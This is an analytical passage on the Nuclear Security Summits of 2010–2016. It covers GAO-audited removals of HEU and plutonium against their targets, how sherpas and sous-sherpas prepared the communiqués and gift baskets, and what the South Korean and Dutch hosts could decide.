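The same audit lists the dates and weights of all the HEU and plutonium that the NNSA's removal programme took out of Ukraine and other countries between April 2009 and December 2013. The total is about 1,580 kg, but the pace was very uneven. The programme removed just 12 kg in the fourteen months from January 2011 to February 2012, then 203 kg in March 2012 from Ukraine, France, Mexico and Sweden, all of which took part in the Seoul summit. It also removed about 160 kg in March 2010, the last full month before the Washington summit.

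This pattern fits the idea that summit dates drove decisions, but does not prove it. A few large shipments dominate the figures, and the programme also moved a very large amount in October 2009, when 187 kg left Poland and no summit was near. The bunching is also better evidence that summits affected when material moved than that they affected whether it moved at all.

The number of countries giving up their HEU is a better measure of lasting change. GAO names eleven that did so during the period (Austria, Chile, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Libya, Mexico, Romania, Serbia, Turkey, Ukraine and Vietnam), and Taiwan did too. The programme treats a country as cleared once less than 1 kg remains. Tobey counts thirteen countries and Taiwan for the whole summit period, and Holgate counts seventeen, but GAO's figure is the safest because GAO lists the countries. Loukianova counts sixteen countries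 that gave up their weapons-usable material in the seventeen years before 2009, so the rate rose from about one country a year to more than two.

Progress slowed after 2014. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2016 index, as reported by the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, seven countries eliminated their weapons-usable nuclear material between 2012 and 2014, but only Uzbekistan had done so since.

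Ratifications of the amended physical protection convention also rose sharply before it entered into force in May 2016. Holgate recalls 20 in 2009 and 100 in 2016, a fivefold increase, while other accounts give a fourfold one. Her round numbers, spoken from memory, are best taken as approximate.

Some of this growth would have come without the summits, since parliaments often take years to approve a treaty. But the text had been ready since 2005 and ratifying it required no new technology, so it was a good candidate for pressure from leaders. At Seoul, governments urged each other to bring the amendment into force by 2014, but they missed that date. Kim, citing an IAEA list from December 2013, counted sixteen summit countries that had not ratified it, including South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, and the United States, which did not ratify until 2015.

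Reactor conversions, by contrast, fell from 18 to 9 in Tobey's five-year counts. The US government's results look better because they include closures. Of the 23 reactors and isotope plants that GAO lists for the four-year effort, operators converted seven to low-enriched uranium and shut down the other sixteen. Seven of the closures were in Russia, and one, in Bulgaria, dates from March 2009, before Obama's Prague speech. Closing a reactor ends its need for HEU, but many of these were probably old and near the end of their lives, so it is hard to credit a summit with their closure.

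### Whether governments met the goal

The president's pledge had no numerical targets, so GAO took them from the Department of Energy's budget request of May 2009, published a month after the speech. The department did most of the American work, and reached two of its four targets:

| Activity, April 2009 to December 2013 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HEU and plutonium removed or disposed of | 1,201 kg | 1,616 kg |
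| HEU diluted in Russia | 2,700 kg | 4,900 kg |
| Buildings with improved security | 43 | 32 |
| Foreign reactors converted or shut down | 34 | 23 |

The department also claimed credit for 1,240 kg of HEU in Britain, which would have made the removal figure much higher. GAO left it out because British operators had already diluted the material, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s.

The department did best on targets measured in kilograms. It missed its target for improving security at buildings, the activity closest to the pledge's literal meaning. The 32 buildings counted toward that target were all at three sites in Russia. The department also completed work at a Mexican site during the period and at Pelindaba in South Africa in January 2015, but neither site was part of the target. The dilution of Russian HEU was well above target but came to less than 1% of the HEU that Russia is thought to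 hold.

Officials blamed political problems, such as lack of access to key sites, and technical ones. Some high-performance reactors in Europe could not convert because nobody had finished developing a suitable low-enriched fuel. Officials also told GAO that 34 reactors was an unfair target because conversions take many years and they revised their plans annually. Their objection to the number is reasonable, but the department lowered its targets in later budget requests, which shows that it had expected more at the outset.

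Governments did not meet the goal by any of the possible dates. In late 2014 the department still listed 2,259 kg of material abroad for removal or disposal, more than it had dealt with during the entire effort. Eleven foreign sites together held over 3,500 kg of American-supplied HEU, and US officials had not visited any of them in more than twenty years to check whether they met the IAEA guidelines. The administration could not say whether the material at those sites was vulnerable under its own definition.

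Outsiders had expected the goal to be missed. GAO wrote in 2010 that it "seems unrealistic", mainly because countries such as Russia would not admit to weaknesses. Davenport and colleagues wrote in 2012 that it would not be met by 2014. The Dutch and Australian sherpas attended their meeting, so people inside the process knew this too.

### Ready projects or stuck ones

The summits may also have contributed less to the gains than it appears. On this view, most of the projects completed by the summit deadlines were already close to completion, and the leaders took credit for work that officials had done earlier.

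There is a good deal of evidence that the four-year effort drew on projects that were already nearly finished. The NNSA began drafting its plan in 2008, in response to Obama's campaign promises. More than a third of the material removed during the effort, by weight, had left before the first summit opened, including 324 kg from a single Polish reactor. Davenport and colleagues wrote in 2012 that governments had already dealt with much of the "low-hanging fruit". The slowdown after 2014 is also consistent with the supply of such projects running out.

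Tobey, however, pointed out that many of these projects had been stuck waiting for final approval. He had helped run the NNSA from 2006 to 2009, so he knew the backlog first-hand, though he also had some interest in saying that his agency had left its work in good order. *Nuclear Security Summits under Review* (Weitz, 2012) reports that Holgate made a similar point at a 2012 conference in Moscow. She said that governments had been pursuing roughly the same aims since the G7 countries met with Russia in 1996, and that the main difficulty had always been getting them to take concrete measures.

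These two accounts are compatible, because a project can need only one more signature and still wait years for it, as Ukraine's did. The harvesting argument is strongest for material removed before April 2010, although the coming summit may have sped up some of those removals. It is weaker for later removals, which almost stopped for fourteen months and then resumed in four countries in the month of a summit. That pattern would be odd if the remaining projects had been moving toward completion at their own pace.

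The summits' deadlines helped prompt governments to act when they had no strong reason to refuse, but were much less effective at changing a refusal. After the Washington summit, for example, South Africa agreed to return some spent American-supplied fuel, and 5.8 kg of HEU left the country in August 2011. But it kept the hundreds of kilograms of HEU left over from its former weapons programme.

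## Sherpas and sous-sherpas: how the summits were prepared

At the Nuclear Security Summits, the sherpas and their deputies, the sous-sherpas, prepared the decisions that leaders would announce. The organizers borrowed both titles from the G7 and G20, where such officials prepare every leaders' meeting. Samore, the first US sherpa, explained the name to reporters three days before the 2010 summit, in the White House's *Press Briefing to Preview The Nuclear Security Summit*. He said that sherpas lead the way up and keep the important climbers safe, and that if they fail, "they fall off the mountaintop first". A columnist for the NZ Herald thought the word made "dull but indispensable grey officials" sound daring.

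### What the job required

Holgate writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that a sherpa must be able to speak with authority about what the leader wants and worries about, and must coordinate the government at home so that it delivers what the leader promises.

The work at home is probably harder, because responsibility for nuclear material is usually split among an energy ministry, a regulator, the police, customs, the intelligence services and sometimes the armed forces. A sherpa who speaks well for the president but cannot get the energy ministry to give up a reactor's fuel will have nothing to report at the next summit.

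"Sherpa" is a role that an official takes on for a summit, often alongside another post. Davenport and Horner report in *Securing the 2014 Summit* that Piet de Klerk was still the Dutch ambassador to Jordan when he became his country's sherpa in mid-2012. An ambassador represents a government to another government or an international body on every subject, and has little say over ministries at home. A special envoy handles a single subject, such as disarmament, mainly by talking to other diplomats, and neither an envoy nor an ambassador needs regular access to the leader.

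Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, was also its special envoy for disarmament and non-proliferation, and he addressed a conference in Brussels as envoy in February 2012, seven weeks before the Seoul summit. Bauwens (2012), in *EU Non-Proliferation Policy and Implementation*, argued that the European Union should revisit its 2003 strategy on weapons of mass destruction and work more through ad hoc coalitions than through the traditional treaty bodies. As envoy he was trying to persuade other diplomats about European policy, whereas his job as sherpa was to prepare a succession of Belgian prime ministers for particular meetings.

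Diehl and Humphrey write in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* that the guidelines for the first summit required every invited country to appoint a sherpa. The sherpas held very different posts. Samore worked in the White House. Kim Bong-hyun, South Korea's sherpa for the Seoul summit, was a deputy minister in the foreign ministry. Australia's sherpa ran the national office for nuclear safeguards. Gill was a diplomat and India's sherpa, as Sethi (2020) notes in *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, a review of Gill's history of the summits. That history is the fullest account by a participant.

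A member of the president's staff can easily find out what the president thinks, while the head of a technical office knows far more about physical security and nuclear fuel but is likely to be further from the prime minister. Some delegations will therefore have met Holgate's two requirements better than others, so the requirements are best read as what the organizers wanted.

Holgate provided most of the continuity on the American side. She stayed throughout, at first as sous-sherpa, or deputy, and at some point as sherpa, according to the Belfer Center's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summits*. Samore held his White House post from 2009 to 2013, as he recalls in an essay for the Belfer Center. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall then became the White House coordinator for defence policy, weapons of mass destruction and arms control, the title the Council on Foreign Relations used when introducing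 her. Her portfolio covered the subject Samore had handled as sherpa.

### Preparing the first summit

Preparations for the April 2010 summit took about nine months from Holgate's arrival at the White House. Once governments had named their sherpas, the sherpas met three times and the sous-sherpas met several more times. Japan and the Netherlands were among the hosts of preparatory conferences, where officials began work on the communiqué.

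The sherpas oversaw the documents and spent a good deal of time on the agenda and schedule. Samore said the sous-sherpas "get into the real details". Holgate chaired the sous-sherpas' meetings, where they negotiated the communiqué, identified possible national pledges and heard briefings on nuclear terrorism and how to prevent it.

The communiqué began as an American draft. Joyce Connery, an Energy Department official on loan to the National Security Council, co-wrote the documents on which it was based, according to a deputy energy secretary quoted by the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US federal employees. This gave the host an advantage, because the other 46 governments were amending a text whose structure and topics the Americans had chosen. But each of those governments had to accept the final text, which limited what the Americans could keep.

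Obama had told his staff that he did not want a "gauzy" communiqué. "So we got him a geeky set of communiqués and work plans," Samore said at the end of the summit, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Ben Rhodes, Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications* (2010). The texts were technical enough that the White House gave reporters a glossary, but they were less ambitious than their detail suggests. In the Stanley Foundation's *Planning for Success at the 2012 Seoul*, Tobey points out that the leaders did not agree on a minimum level of protection for weapons-usable material or on a date for ending civilian use of HEU. The communiqué did not mention civilian plutonium as an issue, and the leaders did not commit to investigating known cases in which weapons-grade material had gone missing.

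### Wish lists and pledges

All the governments negotiated the communiqué together, but US officials used their wish lists to seek pledges from one country at a time. Connery set up regional working groups to plan for the weaknesses of particular countries, and coordinated the work with the intelligence agencies, three departments and the US nuclear regulator.

The embassies made their requests through démarches, which are formal messages from one government to another. Holgate writes that US officials offered technical assistance or "simply political encouragement". Connery supported hundreds of visits and meetings over several months. The team asked for commitments that a government could carry out within two years, in time for the next summit.

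The United States also made a pledge that it hoped others would copy. The IAEA runs a peer-review service, in which foreign experts visit a country and assess how well it protects its nuclear material. Governments tended to see these visits as help for countries that could not manage alone. A rich country with a large nuclear programme could change that view far better by hosting a review than by making diplomatic requests. The United States had never asked for one, but at the 2010 summit it promised to invite reviewers to a government research reactor that ran on HEU. Britain and France made similar promises there. Holgate says in *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration* that requests for reviews then rose significantly.

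On the closing day, Samore told reporters that almost every country had brought something new. Holgate, speaking a few minutes later, put the number at about 30 of the 50 participants. Her figure is more reliable because it agrees with the lists that others compiled afterwards. She also had a late addition for her slide, an agreement on detecting radioactive material at ports that Argentina had signed with the United States that afternoon.

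Bilateral pressure did not always work, even when the Americans changed their offer. South Africa did not accept security as a reason to give up its HEU, because the material was already under IAEA safeguards. These inspections check whether a state is diverting material to weapons. They do not prevent theft, but Holgate says South African officials did not take the terrorist risk seriously. The US team then tried presenting the removal as a commercial deal, with what she calls "attractive packages". South Africa still refused, which she blames partly on poor relations between the two governments under President Jacob Zuma.

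Leaders' briefings came at the end of the preparations. Connery provided briefing material for Obama, and other leaders relied on their own officials. The White House also used foreign embassies in Washington to reach the leaders. In February 2016, about two months before the last summit, Holgate and her colleague Scott Roecker briefed senior foreign diplomats on the sherpa meetings and on what their heads of state would be doing. Meridian, which works with diplomats in Washington, helped organize the session.

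Connery negotiated the pledges and also tracked whether governments fulfilled them. US officials, who had a stake in the result, said that governments had fulfilled about 90% of their 2010 commitments by the spring of 2012. The Arms Control Association put the figure at about 80%.

### How an idea moved between summits

Before the first summit began, Samore was planning for the sherpas to meet about every six months to judge progress. He expected the next meeting to be in Buenos Aires by the end of 2010, with two or three more before Seoul. Preparations for the 2014 summit ran at a similar pace. Sherpas met in Istanbul in November 2012, sous-sherpas in The Hague in April 2013, and sherpas again in Ottawa that October.

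Some of the ideas came from outside these official meetings. In July 2012, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Holgate's former employer, began an informal series of meetings called the Global Dialogue. There, officials could try out proposals with outside experts and people from industry before raising them in formal talks. Several sherpas and sous-sherpas attended.

The best-documented proposal to take this route was "international assurances", in which a government would give others enough information to be confident that its nuclear material was secure, without revealing how its guards worked. The Global Dialogue discussed it in October 2012, and participants offered it to the sherpas in Istanbul a month later. By April 2013 the sous-sherpas were discussing how to put it into practice.

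According to NTI's *Third Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities* (2013), Australia's sherpa told a meeting in Annecy, France, that the sous-sherpas generally liked the idea of "assurances" but had several worries. Governments did not want to weaken the principle that each state is responsible for its own security. They were used to treating security as confidential, and they feared more bureaucracy. The name was also a problem because it recalled "negative security assurances", promises by nuclear-armed states not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Some governments preferred "building confidence". The Australian sherpa replied that the outcome mattered more than the label.

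When fifty governments must approve a text, the choice of words can determine how much of a proposal survives. NTI's *Fostering Nuclear Security Leadership and Innovation* (2023) counts a passage in the 2014 communiqué as a success for the dialogue. NTI had proposed a global system that would apply "international standards and best practices, consistently and globally". The leaders acknowledged the need for a stronger "architecture" that included accepted "guidance and good practices". The change from "standards" to "guidance" matters because a government can fail to meet a standard but can treat guidance as advice.

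The idea advanced further outside the communiqué. At Annecy, one group worked out in detail how governments could use IAEA peer reviews to provide assurance. Ten months later, 35 countries promised periodic reviews in a gift basket at The Hague. It is hard to prove that the Annecy work led to this promise, but Holgate was a lead speaker on assurances there, and her government co-sponsored the gift basket.

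### Two texts that lost their force

Negotiation could weaken the wording, most clearly in the 2016 communiqué, where other governments reduced the principle that leaders cannot delegate their responsibility for nuclear material to the phrase "conscious of our responsibility".

The original version would have made a head of government personally accountable for whether a reactor was properly secured. The final version contains no commitment, since a leader can be conscious of a responsibility and still leave it entirely to a minister.

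The resistance most likely arose because governments were used to describing nuclear security as a duty of the state. Samore said in 2010 that countries "insist" on this. Moving the duty to a named person was a real change. Leaders had delegated the drafting of this sentence to their officials, so a sherpa who accepted it would have been making a promise on behalf of a leader who might not have wanted it.

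A second set of texts was weakened during the same summit's preparations, which ran from October 2014 to April 2016. The United States wanted the last meeting to produce something new, but arguments about procedure took up several months, according to *Coming Full Circle* (Gill, 2020). To speed things up, the United States had informal groups work on what summit countries would do after 2016 in selected international bodies, which is the subject of the five action plans the leaders adopted.

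A small group of interested governments can agree on more, and faster, than fifty can. But the drafts then had to go to the full sherpa meeting, where, Gill writes, the sherpas renegotiated them "back to familiar common denominators". He judges that the attempt succeeded only partially. Findlay's "wish list" complaint about the IAEA plan fits that judgement.

Governments that still wanted to attend weakened the drafts. Russia had dropped out of the preparations, although Washington kept it informed until late 2015, so the procedure is a more likely cause than Russia. A small group can save time on drafting, but it cannot consent for governments that were not in the room, and those governments have good reason to reopen a text they did not write.

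### Ways around the consensus rule

Gift baskets let willing countries avoid this problem. In 2016, Norway sponsored one on reducing civilian use of HEU, and 20 other countries joined. The Global Dialogue had helped develop it.

A similar proposal, on managing stocks of separated plutonium, failed. Participants in the Global Dialogue agreed in 2015 to support it as a gift basket, but it stalled in formal negotiations and never reached the summit's agenda. NTI does not say who objected. Although no single country can veto a gift basket, a pledge on plutonium means little unless the countries with large stocks sign it. Holgate estimated in 2018 that Japan alone had about 10 tonnes at home and 40 tonnes in Europe.

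Efforts to address military material met the same difficulty. Switzerland raised the issue openly in the summit process, while the United States quietly tried to organize a gift basket among the states with nuclear weapons. According to Gill, neither succeeded.

Governments that disagreed with Washington could use gift baskets too. In 2014, a group of countries that wanted faster disarmament issued one, and they repeated it in 2016. Holgate describes it as more of a declaration than a pledge. The countries said that the largest nuclear threat came from the weapons that states already had, and that disarmament would remove the risk of nuclear terrorism. The US government accepted neither statement. Gill (2020), in *The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague*, calls the gift basket "a double-edged sword" for this reason. The sherpas had kept disarmament from taking over the communiqué, but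 they could not stop a group of participants from publishing its own view at the same summit.

### Gill's theory of learning

Gill thinks the sherpa meetings not only produced texts but also gave governments a way to learn. In her review, Sethi lists the four signs of learning he looks for at each summit: governments abandoned a position, compromised on or adjusted a policy, developed new ideas and a shared understanding, or put a compromise into practice.

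IAEA members had addressed nuclear security in resolutions at their annual General Conference since 1977. Gill (2020), in *Conclusion*, suggests that experts could have kept building a common understanding there at the pace of the least willing. The summits instead required new proposals every two years. Senior policymakers had to engage with technical detail, and specialists who rarely worked together had to agree on a national position.

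Knowledge spread through the sherpa teams. Each government's team brought together experts from different fields and agencies. Members of different teams met repeatedly and could borrow one another's methods. Gill writes that the preparatory meetings for the 2010 summit brought more people in each country into the process and helped spread good practices. Sethi adds that the teams were informal and had little hierarchy, which made contentious issues easier to settle.

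Other people's accounts give this some support. Connery said the first summit had helped officials "develop relationships with a cadre of people" whom they could contact regularly. Moretti, in *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy*, cites an expert who found that some countries wrote a national nuclear security policy for the first time so that their leaders would have something to announce. A government that writes its first policy has to find out which agencies are responsible for what, and it keeps that knowledge after the summit.

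Holgate gives a less flattering account, writing that many sherpa meetings were "absorbed with the mechanics of the summit itself", such as speaking order, the size of delegations and seating. The sherpas probably learned little about uranium in those meetings.

Her remark contradicts Gill less directly than it seems to, because it concerns the sherpas, and she says the sous-sherpas dealt with the substance. Gill's claim covers whole teams, including the sous-sherpas and technical experts. Any learning probably took place mostly among these people, who worked more closely with the material and less closely with the leader.

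The logistics also mattered. In 2010, 50 heads of delegation shared two plenary sessions totaling four hours, which left less than five minutes for each. Obama had asked for a conversation instead of a series of national speeches. Whether he got one depended on who spoke when and for how long, and only the sherpas could tell a king or a president to be brief.

A more serious problem for Gill's theory is that governments may not have come to share a view of the threat. On the day the first summit ended, Samore said it had "really removed that doubt" about whether nuclear terrorism was a serious danger. Holgate, who stood beside him then, admitted in 2018 that the summits had "papered over" the disagreement with communiqués that ranked nuclear terrorism among the greatest threats. Her judgement is more convincing because by then she had seen how the same countries behaved at the IAEA in Vienna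 and had no summit to promote.

This suggests that governments learned how to secure nuclear material more readily than they came to worry about it. Officials can learn to guard a reactor correctly and still regard the exercise as a favour to Washington. Of the items on Gill's list, there is good evidence that governments adjusted policies and put them into practice, as with treaty ratifications and peer reviews, but much weaker evidence that they reached a shared understanding.

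Knowledge also spread only so far within governments. Holgate writes that the organizers had hoped diplomats at bodies such as the IAEA would reflect what their leaders had agreed, but that they did not. Many of these diplomats worked for the same governments as the sherpas, so their reluctance suggests that what a sherpa team learned in the capital did not always reach the country's mission in Vienna. NTI, however, points to some later recovery, as the 2020 ministers' declaration restored substantive language from 2013 that the declaration at the IAEA's 2016 conference had left out.

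Nearly everyone who describes the sherpa meetings took part in them. Samore and Holgate ran them, Bauwens and Gill attended them, and Samore was one of the officials who praised Connery's work for her award. NTI had set up the dialogue it was reporting on. All of them had reason to think the meetings mattered, so their admissions of failure are more valuable than their praise. Readers at least have some means of checking Gill's book, which draws partly on interviews and primary documents and has annexes that include accounts of sherpa meetings, chairmen's summaries and the informal proposals that governments circulated.

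### What the sherpas could do without leaders

Moretti, a researcher at a Vienna institute who writes as an outsider, raises a different objection: the leaders could be seen as merely putting "their seals of approval" on what their sherpas had already agreed. If so, the officials were the real source of the results and could have carried on without the leaders, as the contact group set up in 2016 was supposed to do.

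He is largely right about the communiqués, because officials had settled the wording before the leaders met. The pledges are harder to explain this way, because many of the projects behind them had waited years for a decision that came only when a leaders' meeting was approaching. Moretti himself doubted that governments would give the contact group the same political support once their leaders had no summit at which to present results.

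## What the Korean and Dutch hosts could decide

The United States staged the first and last summits, but South Korea and then the Netherlands held the chair from April 2010 to March 2014. A host has four powers:

- **Adding subjects:** putting something on the agenda that the previous summit left out, or keeping something off it.
- **Setting the format:** deciding how the leaders spend their time, what other events take place around the summit and, to some extent, who attends.
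- **Steering the text:** writing the first draft of the communiqué, chairing the talks on it and judging when a proposal has no chance.
- **Fixing the next meeting:** deciding whether there will be another summit, and when and where.

A host needs more consent from others for some of these decisions than for others. Every participating government has to accept the communiqué and, in practice, the main subjects. The host can decide most of the format alone because it is largely a matter of organization. A further summit needs a government willing to host it.

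### How Seoul became the second host

The United States first offered the second summit to Russia, which declined. *Road to the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit* (Jun, 2012) gives the fullest account of what followed. Jun, a professor at an institute attached to the South Korean foreign ministry, relied partly on Korean press reports.

On 1 April 2010, less than two weeks before the Washington summit, Obama telephoned President Lee Myung-bak about several security issues and asked whether South Korea could host the next summit. Lee responded positively but did not commit. His government accepted at a sherpa meeting on 9 April. At the first session on 13 April, Obama proposed Seoul, the other leaders agreed, and Lee announced the decision to the press immediately afterwards.

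Sharon Squassoni writes instead that Lee proposed to Obama that Seoul should host, but she gives no date or source for this in *Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Jun dates each step and quotes Lee as saying that Obama proposed Seoul. Dover and Pomper, in *Nuclear Security, Post-Fukushima*, also write that the Obama administration suggested the venue after Russia declined. Obama very probably asked first, and Squassoni may be describing Lee's later acceptance.

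Duyeon Kim (2011), in *2012 Nuclear Security Summit*, cites press reports that Obama chose Seoul because he trusted Lee and wanted a close ally to carry on his work. Lee was also due to chair a summit of the G20, the group of major economies, later in 2010, so his officials would have recent experience of a large meeting. The Netherlands, the third host, was also an American ally, so the summits provide no evidence of how Washington would have treated a rival host such as Russia.

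### What Lee wanted

Lee's "Global Korea" foreign policy aimed to give South Korea a role in world affairs that matched the size of its economy. The country had already become the first outside the G8 to chair a G20 summit. Jun writes that Kim Bong-hyun, the South Korean sherpa, said hosting the nuclear summit would show the country's leading status.

Lee may also have had a commercial motive. South Korea won a contract to build reactors in the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and was looking for more buyers. Duyeon Kim suggests that the summit could advertise the country's 32 years of nuclear power without an accident. Her inference is consistent with Jun's report that the government hoped the summit would help restore confidence in nuclear energy after the Fukushima disaster.

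North Korea was the most important subject for South Koreans. In a poll in mid-2011, 36% of them said its nuclear programme should be a key item at the summit, while 10% chose nuclear security. The foreign ministry's work plan for 2011 included using the summit to persuade North Korea to disarm. In Berlin that May, Lee offered to invite the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, if he firmly committed to giving up his nuclear programmes.

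American officials had left North Korea and Iran out of the first summit partly because they feared the meeting would turn into an argument about them. Kim Jong Il died in December 2011 without meeting Lee's condition for an invitation, so nobody found out whether a host could invite a guest Washington had excluded. Lee's government also stayed within the limits set in 2010 by keeping North Korea off the formal agenda, though it was the issue South Korean voters cared about most.

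### Fukushima and the two new subjects

The sherpas began planning the Seoul agenda in Buenos Aires in November 2010. They picked nine issues from the Washington documents, and a different country volunteered to study each. Russia took security culture, the habits and attitudes of the people who guard and run a site. Pakistan took the coordination of existing initiatives, and the Netherlands took nuclear forensics, which traces seized material back to its source.

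In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them partly melted down. According to Dover and Pomper, many Korean experts said their public, living so close to Japan, now worried more about nuclear safety than security. The Obama administration insisted that the summit stay focused on security. The Korean and American governments reached what Dover and Pomper call an "uneasy compromise" in which the summit would discuss safety only where it overlapped with security.

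Nuclear safety and security overlap, since a saboteur who cut the power to a reactor's cooling system could cause the same kind of damage as the tsunami and require much the same emergency response. But they can also conflict, because safety experts generally want to publish what they know about a plant's weaknesses, while security experts want to keep it secret.

South Korea also wanted the summit to cover the radioactive sources that could be used in a dirty bomb. The United States had limited them to one sentence near the end of the 2010 communiqué. It argued that a nuclear explosion, though unlikely, would be catastrophic, and that a dirty bomb was more likely but would do much less harm. After Fukushima, supporters of including radioactive sources could point to the 20 km evacuation zone and ask what an attack with similar effects would do to a large city. Dirty bombs were also the more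 relevant danger for countries that had no HEU or plutonium.

Jun writes that neither the link between nuclear security and safety nor radioactive sources could have entered the agenda without Fukushima. This is convincing for the link with safety, which South Korea added as a tenth topic after the accident. The claim is weaker for radioactive sources, which were already among the nine issues that the sherpas chose in November 2010, four months before the tsunami. Jun notes that these issues were topics for study and not yet agenda items, so the accident may well have put radioactive sources on the agenda.

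South Korea had allies on this point too. It shared the work on radioactive sources with Germany, according to a list of topics from April 2011 that Duyeon Kim reproduces. Gill (2020) writes in *The 2012 Nuclear Security Summit at Seoul* that the change brought the United States into line with Germany and France.

Some governments and many American experts objected that new subjects would dilute the effort to prevent nuclear terrorism. Other governments did not want duties beyond those they had accepted in Washington. The sherpas debated both additions at Helsinki in October 2011 and agreed to include them as long as nuclear security remained the main focus. The host got two subjects that Washington had not wanted, but had to accept a narrow version of one.

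### Steering the Seoul text

South Korean officials wrote the draft communiqué before the sous-sherpas met in Seoul in June 2011. Negotiators revised it there, in Helsinki, and in Delhi in January 2012. The South Koreans had decided on a single document with no separate work plan. It was to be longer than the 2010 communiqué but shorter than the work plan that accompanied it.

The host did not run these talks alone. At Helsinki, Kim Bong-hyun shared the chair with Gary Samore, the American sherpa, under an arrangement that dated from the Buenos Aires meeting. Kim proposed five principles for the text, and the sherpas adopted them:

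1. Nuclear security would remain the centre of the discussion.
2. The text would keep continuity with the Washington summit but also show progress.
3. Participation and national commitments would remain voluntary.
4. The summit would not create a new nuclear security regime.
5. Governments would respect Obama's vision of securing all vulnerable material within four years.

Nearly all of these restricted what the host could write. Jun explains that they were needed to speed up the negotiations because some states would accept nothing beyond the 2010 agreements and the existing rules. In effect, Kim accepted a less ambitious text so that everyone would sign it.

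He also had to keep subjects off the agenda. At a 2013 discussion among sherpas, summarized in the Asan Institute's *Nuclear Security Summit* (2013), Kim recalled that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had pressed him to add non-proliferation. His refusal was controversial. The same countries complained that the states with the most nuclear material were not doing their share to secure it. A related dispute over disarmament lasted longer. According to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, written two years after the last summit, several states wanted stronger language on disarmament, which delayed agreement on the communiqué until days before the leaders met.

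The final 2012 communiqué covered more topics than the 2010 one but was less firm. The Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of non-governmental experts, counted 18 actions in 11 areas in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012). It called the agreement a remarkable achievement for 53 states but said the outcome "left a lot to be desired". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that "we will" in the 2010 communiqué had become "we encourage" in 2012.

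Samore was also unhappy with the result, though he had co-chaired the talks. At the 2013 discussion he said that much of the long Seoul text had been too technical for the negotiators to understand fully, and he advised the Dutch to write a short, general one. When a host adds subjects to a consensus document, every extra paragraph gives some government another reason to ask for weaker wording.

### Changing the form of the summit

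Seoul had more freedom over the form of the meeting. It welcomed new participants if they would contribute something useful, and six more countries came. Washington had also been flexible about numbers, as it planned to invite about 20 countries to the 2010 summit and ended up with 47.

Lee also appointed a fifteen-member advisory group that included Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. According to Jun, the government expected to use such informal settings to raise subjects that the summit could not take up, including North Korea. At its first meeting, in November 2011, the group supported the host's position by calling for the summit to strengthen both safety and security after Fukushima.

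Seoul's most lasting changes were gift baskets and national progress reports. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch sherpa, was not there at the time, but he told Davenport and Horner he had heard that gift baskets came up shortly before the summit as a way to generate more enthusiasm. Some governments refused to sign because the idea was new and they had no time to study it. Some of the signed baskets lost momentum as soon as the summit ended.

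It is unclear who thought of the "gift baskets". They appeared under South Korean chairmanship, but American officials were closely involved in the preparations, so the host can claim only part of the credit. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments against infectious disease, later adopted the method under the name "action packages".

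Gill describes the progress reports as a "soft voluntary" mechanism. A compulsory report would have needed everyone's consent, and several governments were already resisting new duties.

### Choosing the Dutch

South Korea had little say over who would host the next summit. In January 2012, while South Korea still held the chair, the Dutch foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal, told members of parliament that the Netherlands had been asked to organize the 2014 summit. DutchNews' *The Netherlands asked to organise third nuclear security summit* (2012) reported that world leaders still had to confirm the invitation. The Royal House of the Netherlands' *King to host dinner for heads of NSS delegations* states that President Obama made the request.

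Lee's advisers had supported holding a third summit, but the American president picked the host country. Much as in 2010, Washington and the new host agreed first, and the other leaders approved afterwards.

The Dutch government called the request "a sign of trust", according to Arms Control Today's *Dutch to Host '14 Nuclear Security Summit*. At the first summit, Jan Peter Balkenende, then prime minister, had argued for an international tribunal to investigate countries that supply terrorists with nuclear material, and had suggested The Hague as the ideal place for it. The 2014 summit was much less legalistic, but it suited The Hague, which already housed the International Court of Justice and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

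### What the Dutch wanted

De Klerk set out the Dutch priorities in his interview with Davenport and Horner in October 2013, five months before the summit. He wanted closer cooperation between governments and the nuclear industry, with an independent regulator between them. He also wanted countries to share information about the quality of their security, and to make more use of science, especially forensics. The Netherlands had a practical interest in forensics because officials needed to trace the origin of scrap metal containing nuclear material that passed through the port of Rotterdam.

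De Klerk thought that companies often had to carry out regulations that did not work in practice, and that regulators should consult them beforehand. He also hoped that the communiqué would endorse "performance-based inspections", in which inspectors go beyond a checklist of items such as fences and cameras and assess whether the company could stop a thief.

De Klerk thought the timing of the industry summit was a mistake he could correct. In Seoul, nuclear companies had met on 23 March 2012, three days before the leaders and on the same day the sherpas had planned a final drafting meeting. That was too late for the companies' conclusions to influence the communiqué, and De Klerk said there had been hardly any contact between the two events. Soon after winning the chairmanship, the Dutch asked Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, to organize the next industry summit and have preliminary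 conclusions ready in time for the sherpas. Members of the industry working groups joined part of the sherpa meeting in Ottawa in October 2013, and De Klerk expected a joint statement from them by mid-December.

The Dutch could arrange this timetable themselves, but they could not control the outcome. Governments disagreed about whether leaders should mention a meeting of company executives, and De Klerk said that the chairman "can't force that issue". The companies also disagreed among themselves. In the Arms Control Association's *From Sprint to Marathon*, Deepti Choubey of NTI writes that state-owned or state-dependent companies had blocked discussion of civilian plutonium at the industry summits.

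De Klerk linked information sharing to peer reviews. A government could reassure its neighbours, for example, by showing that it had invited an IAEA review team and acted on the findings. The Netherlands had received several of these teams in six or seven years and accepted all but a few of their recommendations. Choubey notes that the Dutch also published their review, except for the appendix about particular facilities. De Klerk said that more than half of the summit countries had accepted such reviews, up from fewer than five when the summits began. He conceded that reviews were easier for a country with a small nuclear industry, like his own.

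### The communiqué first

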